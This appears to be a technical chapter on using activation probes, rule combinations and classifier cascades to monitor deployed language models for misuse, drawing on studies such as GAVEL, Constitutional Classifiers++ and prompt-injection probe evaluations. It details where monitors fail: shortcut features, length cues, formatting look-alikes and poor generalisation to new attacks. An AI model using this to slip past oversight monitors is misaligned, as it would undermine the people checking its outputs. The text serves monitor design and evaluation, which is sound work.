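For each element, GPT-4.1 wrote 300 short texts that express it. The monitored model then received each text with an instruction to revise the text while thinking about the element, for example "Think about making threats while revising the following". The detector was trained on the activations of the tokens the model wrote in reply. This worked better than having the model just read the texts.

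The procedure trains the detector on activations from the model's own writing, but the detector may learn to detect the instruction instead of the element. This can't fully explain GAVEL's results, since the test conversations don't contain the instruction.

The detector uses the outputs of the attention sublayers in the middle and later layers. On Mistral-7B, these gave an average true positive rate of 95.5%, compared with 82.3% for activations inside the feedforward sublayers. A small recurrent network processes five tokens at a time and returns 23 probabilities, which don't have to add up to one, so it can detect several elements at once.

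In training, however, each text counts as positive for one element and negative for the other 22. This avoids having to write examples of every combination, but the labels are wrong wherever a text contains two elements, such as a threat about unpaid taxes. In 54% of the dialogues that Rozenfeld and colleagues analysed, the detector reported several elements on at least one token. It can therefore report elements together, but this result doesn't show that all of them were present.

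The rules are applied to a presence window, which records an element as present if the detector found it in any of the last N tokens. In the experiments, N usually covered the entire conversation. This lets a rule connect a scammer's friendly opening with a request for money ten messages later, but it can also connect unrelated events, and longer conversations give every element more chances to be detected by mistake. A long window is especially risky in rules that use "not". If the retailer's rule checked for a checkout anywhere in the conversation, one purchase would prevent the payment alarm from going off in any later message.

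A yes-or-no rule also has no single threshold to adjust. For elements joined by "and", Rozenfeld and colleagues therefore define a rule score, the geometric mean of the probabilities:

S = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ)^(1/k)

Two elements at 0.9 and 0.1 give a combined score of 0.3, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5, so one missing element lowers the score sharply. The retailer could calibrate a threshold on this score as it would for a single probe.

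### GAVEL's rules and results

Rozenfeld and colleagues compared nine rules with a classifier trained directly on the nine misuse categories. For each category they had 150 misuse conversations, 50 of them reserved for setting thresholds, and 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The table gives percentages for Mistral-7B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse conversations caught and the share of harmless conversations not flagged.

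| Category | Rule | FPR, rule | FPR, classifier | Balanced accuracy, rule | Balanced accuracy, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phishing | create content and (click, provide or personal information) | 0 | 35 | 97 | 82 |
| SQL injection (attacks on databases) | write SQL and incorrect SQL | 0 | 3 | 94 | 97 |
| delusional thinking | conspiracies and (emotional engagement, posing as human or flattery) | 0 | 7 | 95 | 93 |
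| anti-LGBTQ content | create content and LGBTQ+ and (threats or hate speech) | 0 | 3 | 100 | 98 |
| election propaganda | create content and electoral politics | 2 | 12 | 98 | 75 |
| racism | create content and ethnic identity and (threats or hate speech) | 0 | 2 | 99 | 95 |
| tax scam | threats and taxation | 2 | 1 | 92 | 99 |
| romance scam | emotional engagement and (any instruction or payment tools) and (building trust or posing as human) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 98 |
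| shopping scam | personal information and payment tools and any instruction | 0 | 0 | 95 | 89 |
| average | | under 1 | 7 | 96 | 92 |

Rozenfeld and colleagues conclude that classifiers trained on whole categories pick up irrelevant patterns and that rules avoid this problem. Most of the gap in false positive rate comes from phishing and elections, and without those two the classifier's average rate is about 2%. The classifier was also trained only on malicious dialogues, without hard negatives that would have helped it recognize harmless talk about elections. It was given these dialogues without the instruction to revise them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using rules.

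On ordinary conversations, by contrast, GAVEL had a higher FPR than the category classifier. The rates were 8.8% and 3% on UltraChat, a general collection of chats, and 0.8% and 0% on DialogSum, a set of everyday dialogues. At 8.8%, the retailer's 10,000 daily conversations would produce 880 false alarms. The near-zero rates on the harmless test sets are therefore poor predictors of a rule set's FPR in deployment.

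GPT-4.1 wrote all the misuse conversations, the harmless ones, and the texts used to train the detector, so the detector may have partly learned how GPT-4.1 writes a threat. GPT-5 checked the conversations. In tests on existing safety datasets, an automated tool generated the elements and rules, and the true positive rate was 76% for phishing, 97% for political content, and 91% and 98% for two kinds of hate speech. Rozenfeld and colleagues give no false positive rates for these tests, so it is unclear how useful the generated rules would be.

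For shopping scams, the false positive rate is 0%, 4% or 14%, depending on the experiment in the paper. It could be even higher for a real shop, because a normal checkout involves personal information, a way to pay and an instruction to enter something, which is nearly everything the rule tests for.

The election rule has a similar weakness, because a neutral article about a candidate also satisfies it. Rozenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the same conversations from their text. When given the definitions behind the rules, GPT-4 caught 85% of the propaganda but also flagged 30% of the harmless election conversations. Without the definitions, it flagged none of the harmless conversations but caught only 66% of the propaganda. GAVEL flagged 1% to 2% of the harmless conversations, which may mean its "create content" detector responds to something narrower than its name.

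Averaged over the nine categories, GPT-4 with the definitions caught about as much misuse as GAVEL (94%). GAVEL needs far less computation, adding 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral-7B takes per token. Because the elements are defined by texts, others can reuse the texts and rules on another model, although they must train a new detector. The same set worked on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with noisier results on the weaker ones. In Spanish and Mandarin, four of the rules caught 86% to 98% of misuse with a false positive rate of at most 2%, although the training texts were in English.

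The rules are also easy to inspect, since each alarm shows the elements and tokens that caused it. If the phishing rule flags a newsletter, staff can see that "create content" and "click" fired and decide whether to change the rule, which takes no training, or retrain a detector. Choosing the elements is harder. Rozenfeld and colleagues say that narrow elements make rules unwieldy and broad ones cause false alarms again, so they recommend starting from one concrete misuse and listing the few elements it involves.

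### Training a classifier on the scores

A rule ignores how far each score is from its threshold. If the payment probe reads 1.4 and its threshold is 1.5, an "and" rule stays silent even when every other detector is far above its own threshold. A trained combination can use the near miss:

s = v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + … + v₅₀s₅₀ + b

Here s₁ to s₅₀ are the fifty probes' scores, and logistic regression on labelled conversations finds the weights v and the constant b. Because it has fifty inputs instead of thousands, this classifier needs far fewer examples than a new probe on raw activations. But the labels have to describe the final decision, "staff should review this conversation", and the retailer may have few confirmed cases. If most of those involve French customers, the classifier may give weight to whichever probe responds to French.

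A weighted sum can reproduce some rules exactly. If each detector outputs 1 or 0, A has a weight of 3, and B, C and D have a weight of 1 each, the sum reaches a threshold of 4 only when A and at least one of the others fire, which is the phishing rule. A weighted sum can't reproduce the romance rule, because that rule requires one element from each of two lists. Suppose x and x′ are on one list, y and y′ are on the other, and emotional engagement is present. The pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′) must each reach the threshold, while (x, x′) and (y, y′) must each stay below it. The first two pairs contain the same four elements as the last two, so their total weights are equal and no choice of weights can satisfy all four conditions. This kind of rule requires products of scores or a small neural network, which are harder to inspect.

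Even a plain weighted sum is harder to interpret than it looks. The payment and refund probes overlap, so the fit may give one a large positive weight and the other a negative one, and fitting on a different sample of conversations could reverse them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined two detectors of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons: a linear probe and a separately trained language model. A weighted average of their scores let through fewer attacks than either detector alone. It also beat a combination of two language models, which takes more compute to run. The probe's scores were less correlated with the language model's than the two language models' scores were with each other, so averaging cancelled more of the errors.

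Researchers at Anthropic chose the weights on the test data, which favours the combinations. The effect is probably small here, because equal weights did nearly as well. A classifier with fifty weights could overfit much more.

### Passing suspicious cases to a larger model

A cascade runs further checks only on the inputs that the probes flag. In the earlier example, the medical advice probe screened 100,000 conversations, ten of which were real cases. On its own, at an FPR of 0.1%, it caught seven of the ten and raised 100 false alarms. In a cascade, the retailer can lower the probe's threshold until its FPR is 5%, where it catches 97.5% of real cases, and have a language model read the roughly 5,000 conversations it flags. If the model recognizes 95% of the real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless conversations, the cascade catches nine of the ten real cases, again with 100 false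 alarms.

This depends on the model making different mistakes from the probe. The probe wrongly passed on the 5,000 harmless conversations, many of which may be descriptions of vitamins. If the model also flags 20% of them, it will raise 1,000 false alarms. The model also can't catch a case that the probe failed to pass on. With a whole bank, the retailer has to limit the total share of conversations that the probes pass on, because fifty probes with low thresholds could together send most conversations to the model.

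### The high-stakes study

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tests both a single probe and a cascade. The probes are meant to detect whether a conversation could have serious real-world consequences, as when someone asks for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote paired high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then messages that people in those situations might send. The messages varied in language, tone, length and style. The researchers removed ambiguous examples and those that a simple word-based classifier could recognize from words like "trivial", leaving about 8,000.

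McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical records, mental health posts and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these too, and they again dropped the ambiguous cases, which makes the test easier than real traffic. In a post about the study, they report that people agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time and with one another 77.6% of the time.

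The attention probe's mean AUROC was 0.916, similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 16 billion for an 8-billion-parameter model, so the study claims a millionfold reduction in computation. This figure excludes the operations that produce the activations, because the monitored model performs them anyway.

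At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. The probe also misclassified a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes because of the word "emergency". The researchers conclude that such a probe shouldn't be used to act on users directly but could work as a filter.

The cascade passed conversations on to a language model when their probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scoring only 40% of the conversations, the cascade did as well as that model did alone on all of them. Adding a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter model to the probe improved the results even though that model was worse than the probe, but adding a prompted model of the same size made them much worse. No cascade beat the best language model, a prompted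 Llama-3.3-70B.

The researchers don't recommend choosing cases this way in deployment, where they would expect a high-stakes result to lead to further checks. The method also relies on test sets in which half the conversations are high-stakes, so the median falls among the doubtful ones. If one conversation in 10,000 contains medical advice, the median conversation is plainly harmless, and the retailer should send on the highest-scoring conversations instead. The Gemini cascade, by contrast, used two fixed limits and sent on the cases that scored between them.

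Labelled examples from the target data can help more than a second model. According to McKenzie and colleagues, adding 32 of them to the probe's training raised its mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any of the language models. The retailer should label some of its own conversations before paying for a cascade.

McKenzie and colleagues also suggest running "50+ concept-specific probes" on every interaction. For example, a monitor could combine a deception probe with a high-stakes probe, because deception matters more when the stakes are high. They think it plausible that probes for different concepts would fail in different ways, which is when rules reduce false alarms. They raise this as a question for future work and didn't test it.

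### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's cascade shows what this approach can save on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described an earlier system that added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced that system's separate checks of prompts and replies with a single language model that reads each reply together with its prompt. This made the system harder to fool but 50% more expensive. They then put cheaper detectors in front of the language model.

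The final version starts with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects. In the experiments that led to this design, on Claude Sonnet 4, the best probe read every layer, and reading fewer made it worse. Training such a probe is awkward because the labels cover whole conversations, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful conversation often opens harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to score the opening as harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's loss by

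wₜ = e^(zₜ) / (sum of e^(z) over all positions)

where zₜ is the averaged score at token t. A position with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3, so the harmless opening hardly counts. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalizes any confident false alarm. Averaging and weighting each helped, and together they worked best.

When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a language model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the language model's. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the language model, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges sent.

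The table compares four versions and gives each one's cost relative to the oldest. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative cost | Share of traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate checks of prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| one language model, prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
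| small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| probe, then probe and language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The final system costs about a fortieth as much as the single language model. Part of this saving comes from a newer version of the language model that costs a third as much to run, so the cascade accounts for a factor of about 14.

The paper's comparison of a 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% overstates the improvement. The 0.38% comes from the earlier study, and a version of the older design has a rate of only 0.073% in the table. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. These figures count all refusals, including correct ones, so they are not false positive rates.

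The evidence that the probe made the system more secure is also weak. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous version's rate, they would have expected 1.7 in that many attempts, and would have found one or none about half the time. A safer conclusion is that the probe cut the cost to an eighth of the previous version's without an obvious loss of security.

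### Choosing a combination for each alarm

The retailer can use different methods for different alarms. Payment requests are common and the exception for checkouts is easy to state, so a rule that uses the shop's checkout record is enough. Medical advice is rare and easy to confuse with product information, so it makes sense to have a language model check the conversations that the probe selects. A trained combination can wait until staff have reviewed several hundred alarms, because their verdicts provide the labels it needs.

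Whichever method it uses, the retailer should measure false alarms on the final decision by running harmless conversations through the whole sequence of detectors, rules and models. It should also save every detector's score with the final decision, so that staff can tell whether a missed case fell below a probe's threshold, failed to match a rule, or was misclassified by the language model.

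## Testing what an alarm shows

The saved scores show that the payment probe fired, but not what made it fire. An alarm can support three claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The activations contain readable information about payment requests. | Compare the probe with one fitted on random labels, or on a network with random weights. |
| The probe responds to payment requests, not to something that tends to accompany them. | Compare it with classifiers that read only the text, and run it on cases that differ only in the request. |
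| The model uses this information when it writes. | Change the information in the activations and measure how the replies change. |

If the retailer only wants to find replies that ask for card numbers, the probe only has to respond to such requests. If the retailer plans to change the assistant's behaviour by editing activations, or to treat an alarm as a sign of intention, it also needs evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects.

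### Whether activations contain more than the text

The model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain anything about the label that the text lacks. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this observation into a proof. Let X be the text, Y the label and H = f(X) the activations. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Processing can lose information but never add any, so I(Y; H) is at most I(Y; X). If no two texts produce the same activations, some function f⁻¹ can also recover the text from H. Therefore

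I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; H) ≥ I(Y; f⁻¹(H)) = I(Y; X)

The activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, and that they would learn about language from a perfect probe but nothing about the network.

They also acknowledge the main reply, that a network can make information easier to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made this precise in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They fix a family of predictors, such as all linear probes, and measure how much the input reduces the uncertainty left by the best predictor in the family. Unlike mutual information, this usable information can increase when the input is processed.

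For example, suppose two entries are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is "yes" when they are equal. The entries determine the label, so they contain one bit of information about it. But no linear probe can do better than guessing, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer computes the product of the entries, a linear probe can read the label perfectly, and the usable information rises to one bit. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives decrypting a text as another example. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation that encodes a label in a very nonlinear way may contain much information about it but little that a simple predictor can use.

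Pimentel and colleagues' own results show how much extraction matters. In six of eleven languages, their probes found slightly less information about parts of speech in the activations of BERT, an early language model, than in simple word vectors. In theory the activations can't contain less, and the researchers attribute the result to limited training data.

For the retailer, the advantage of activations is therefore practical. With a few hundred labels and one dot product, a probe may find what a text classifier could find only by repeating much of the model's computation. Whether the probe outperforms a text classifier depends on the classifier's size and training. Beating word counts doesn't show that a probe has found anything hidden from a reader. Gao likewise treats such a gain as evidence that the probe predicts better in the comparison tested, not as evidence of a privileged internal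 state.

### Controls with random labels

A flexible probe can score well by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model. For the real task, the probe predicted each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in all sentences. A probe can solve the control task only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus that on the control task.

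| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but much better at memorizing, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

Pimentel and colleagues object that a probe shouldn't be penalized for memorizing words, since memorizing words is part of knowing a language. Control accuracy also depends on the network being probed, not just the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the network had random weights.

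High selectivity is not enough to show that a detector responds to the intended property. A payment probe that responds to the word "card" could be highly selective, because the word predicts the real labels but not random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

The retailer can build a control task by randomly assigning each product a "yes" or "no" and giving that label to every reply about the product. If a probe learns these labels almost as well as the payment labels, it is flexible enough to memorize products, and the retailer should use a simpler probe or more data.

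Shuffling the labels reply by reply is less useful, because a probe trained on random labels should have a test AUROC near 0.5 whatever a probe can learn from the real labels. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) reports this test for a probe with 107,520 inputs. The probe separated the shuffled training labels perfectly, but its AUROC on correctly labelled test data was 0.492. The perfect training score is more informative, because it shows that a probe this large can fit even random labels.

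### Controls with random networks

A readable label for an SAE latent doesn't show that the network learned the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with their weights replaced by random numbers. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled latent, then used it to judge whether the marked tokens in a text activated the latent.

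In many settings, especially with the larger models, the explanations scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, so the test itself was not broken.

The scores did not capture one difference between the latents. In random networks, latents tended to be active on only one or a few different tokens, while in trained networks they covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. Random weights preserve enough of each word's identity for an SAE to find a latent for "card". "Responds to the word card" is an accurate explanation of that latent, but it is not evidence that the network represents payment requests.

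The same control works for trained probes. The retailer can train a second payment probe on a copy of the model with random weights. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, the first may do little more than recognize words. Its alarms could still be useful, but a list of words might do the same job with less computation.

### Comparing the probe with the text alone

A text-only baseline uses the same labels and data split as the probe, but no activations. If it matches the probe, the test can't show that the probe detects anything beyond surface patterns.

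*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that detect harmful prompts with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counts words and short word sequences. On prompts from the same sources as the training data, the probes were more than 98% accurate, and naive Bayes was mostly above 95%.

A baseline can sometimes score nearly as well as a probe without using the words in the text. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested probes on six models working as agents. The probes had to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads. In the usual evaluation, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. A classifier given only seven numbers, describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, reached 0.91 to 0.98. The benchmark's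 injections arrived at predictable moments and usually made the text longer.

A baseline can also look better than it is. Li and colleagues hid instructions in the text of web pages and in tool outputs. Their probes scored 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier using four numbers scored 1.000 on both. But one of those numbers was the difference in length between the attacked and clean versions of the same step, which is always zero for clean cases and wouldn't be available in real use. The test set was easy to separate by length, so the perfect score doesn't show that the classifier would be a usable detector.

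Probes beat text-only methods in some tests. In *Telling FIBS*, one probe for sabotage had a higher AUROC, and a higher TPR at a 1% FPR, than every language model that read the same steps as text, but the thresholds came from the test data. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which predicts where a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics questions, reports an AUROC of 0.76 for activations and 0.60 to 0.65 for three text classifiers.

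That study also included a baseline fitted on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the stable groups of questions, this baseline missed 64% of the sensitive ones. Combining the other signals with activations gave the highest AUROC but missed 71%. The retailer should therefore compare its probes with non-text signals that take little compute, at the threshold it plans to use.

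### Changing one thing at a time

Comparing matched conditions can show which correlate a probe responds to. The hard negatives used to train the payment probe rely on the same principle, but a test needs to include some contrasts that the training data didn't.

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built detectors for the moment a model looks up a website's name or IP address (its numerical internet address) in a record in the prompt. Across conditions, they varied the record and the question separately.

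| Condition | Record in prompt | Question | Should fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| retrieval | yes | What is the website's IP address? | yes |
| same entity | yes | What category is the website? | no |
| same vocabulary | yes | What does "IP" stand for? | no |
| ordinary | no | What is 67 + 14? | no |
| question only | no | What is the website's IP address? | no |

The researchers trained the detectors on the first four conditions and on rephrased versions of the retrieval question. The detectors read the outputs of selected attention heads, and their AUROC on held-out examples was 1.000 in all five models. Yet the detectors built on 20 heads flagged every question-only prompt, although these prompts contained nothing to look up. After the researchers removed heads that failed a specificity check, the detectors for three Qwen models flagged none of these prompts, but those for two Gemma models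 still flagged all of them.

This could happen because only the positive training examples asked for an address or a website's name, so the wording of the question was enough to separate the classes. Negative examples with the same entity or vocabulary could not rule out this shortcut. In a small test with more natural prompts, the detectors flagged all 25 positive cases but also 13 of 25 negative ones.

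Li and colleagues applied the same idea to images. Using the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read screenshots, their probe detected malicious instructions in web page banners with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced only the banners' content, keeping the position, font and colour the same.

| Banner | AUROC against clean pages | AUROC of malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
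| malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| scrambled letters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe mostly detects that a banner contains text. It could not distinguish malicious instructions from gibberish, but it was somewhat better at distinguishing them from harmless instructions. Part of its response may therefore depend on the text's meaning, or on the typography of the attacks, which the gibberish shared. The test used only 20 browsing tasks and five harmless instructions, and the 95% interval for the 0.489 runs from 0.33 to 0.65.

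Kale and Vishwanath ran similar tests on text. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike is a harmless notice formatted like the attack. The table gives the median percentage that the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5, before and after they added clean twins, look-alikes and plainly formatted attacks to the training data. They also fitted the later probes with a different method, but in known applications most of the drop in false alarms comes from the added data.

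| Test case | Known applications, before | After | New applications, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean twin | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| harmless look-alike | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| harmless instruction to a person | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| attack in plain text | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

Both versions scored an AUROC near 1.00 in the usual evaluation on known applications, so that evaluation could not reveal this difference. The original probes responded partly to the injection itself, since they ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87. Changing the fitting method alone raised this to 0.92, and the new training data raised it further to 0.98.

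### How detectors fail on new data

A shortcut that works in both the training and test sets usually becomes visible only when the data changes. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, then tested them on attacks from other collections.

| Model | Harmful training prompts | Accuracy, same sources | HarmBench attacks caught | AdvBench attacks caught |
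|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept their structure, so that a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts containing words that can sound harmful, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process.

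When asked directly, smaller models from the same three families classified at least 96% of the prompts correctly in each of four collections. The information needed to tell the prompts apart was therefore available to the models, but the probes had learned something else.

Wang and colleagues' results are better evidence against their training data, which had no hard negatives, than against probing itself. They regard the problem as a weakness of probing because changing the layer or the classifier didn't help. But the linear probe that Smith and colleagues trained after correcting such differences had an AUROC of 0.999 on new sources, and Kale and Vishwanath removed most false alarms by changing only the data. The table also shows detection at only one fixed threshold, without AUROCs, so it is unclear how many of the missed attacks a lower threshold would have caught.

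In applications new to the probes, Kale and Vishwanath's improved probes caught only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, while the original probes caught 95%. But the improved probes ranked these attacks above their clean counterparts more reliably (an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.78 for the original probes), so part of the problem was the threshold.

A new threshold can't fix a probe that ranks examples badly. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) trained probes on ordinary data to detect mistaken tool calls, then tested them under changed conditions. In one of these conditions, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B had an AUROC of 0.431, worse than guessing. The entropy of the tool call's tokens, which can be computed without activations, had an AUROC of 0.758.

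The retailer should keep at least one complete source of conversations, such as a new shop or country, out of training and report the detector's results on it separately. Detectors can also fail when the monitored model or a user works against them, and this test doesn't cover that risk.

### Removing or adding a direction

A probe can follow exactly the right feature although the model never uses it. To test whether the model does, one has to change the activations and observe its behaviour. Let u be a unit vector for "asks for payment details". The two basic changes are

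remove: h′ = h − (u·h)u
add: h′ = h + αu

Removal sets the score along u to zero, and addition raises it by α. The rest of the model then runs on h′ instead of h. The retailer can run several hundred prompts with and without the change and count how often the assistant asks for a card number in each case.

Almost any large change can disrupt a model, so the experiment needs controls. One is a change of the same size along a random direction. Another is a task that shouldn't depend on the feature, such as answering questions about delivery. If removing u reduces payment requests but leaves other replies intact, the model probably relies on the information along u. If adding u produces more payment requests, u can influence the behaviour, but the model may not normally use it that way. Results from a very large α are especially hard to interpret, because it creates activations the model never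 produces by itself.

Kadir and colleagues applied the same logic to attention heads and to single entries of the heads' outputs, which they call neurons. They removed one head at a time and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer's first token fell. They then subtracted the average fall on the three negative conditions, so a head that mattered equally in every condition scored zero. They also replaced a head's output in the retrieval prompt with its output from the same-entity prompt, and did the reverse. The first replacement tests whether the model depends on the head's output to retrieve the address, and the second tests whether that output can make the address more likely when the question doesn't ask for it. One to nine heads per model passed these tests and a further check on their activations.

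Detectors still need testing when there is evidence that the model uses the component they read, because the components that mattered most to the model did not always make the best detectors. The neuron whose removal did the most damage was also the most informative about the label in only one of five models. In Qwen3-8B, a detector that read that neuron had an AUROC of only 0.665, while one that read the whole head scored 1.000. The selected heads also helped the models look up other kinds of network data, which the existing detectors recognized less consistently.

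### What a null result leaves open

If removing u changes nothing, the model may not use the feature, or it may hold the same information in several places, so that the other copies make up for the loss. Kadir and colleagues suggest redundancy as a possible reason their methods often disagreed about which neuron mattered. Using a second method to search for heads, they found a set that did as much damage but shared only three to five heads with their original 20. Testing heads or directions one at a time can miss such backups, so the retailer should also remove several together.

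The change may also come too late or in the wrong place. Later tokens can read information from earlier ones, so removing u only at the last token may still let the model get the same information from earlier tokens. For this reason, Kadir and colleagues removed heads at every position.

The direction itself may be wrong for this purpose. The best direction for detecting a feature avoids noise, so it can differ from the direction along which the feature changes the activations. In the earlier example of a whitened detector, the class averages differed by δ = (2, 6) and the best detector was w = (2, 0.67). The part of δ along w has the squared length

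(w·δ)² / |w|² = 64 / 4.44 = 14.4

Removing w reduces the squared length of δ from 40 to 25.6, so the remaining difference between the averages is √(25.6/40) = 80% as long as before. A new detector could still separate the classes by 1.77 standard deviations, compared with 2.83 originally. Removing the difference of means instead would have eliminated the whole gap between the averages.

The retailer can check for this by fitting a new probe after the removal. If the new probe still detects payment requests, the experiment didn't remove the information, and unchanged behaviour proves little. If no probe works any more, unchanged behaviour is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the information, though the model might have used it in an earlier layer.

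The number of trials also limits the conclusion. If none of 100 independent replies changes, the true share that would change could still be as high as 3%, by the same calculation as for latents that reappear in every run. The payment alarm would still be useful after a convincing null result, because staff can use it to find requests for card numbers whether or not the model relies on that direction to write them.
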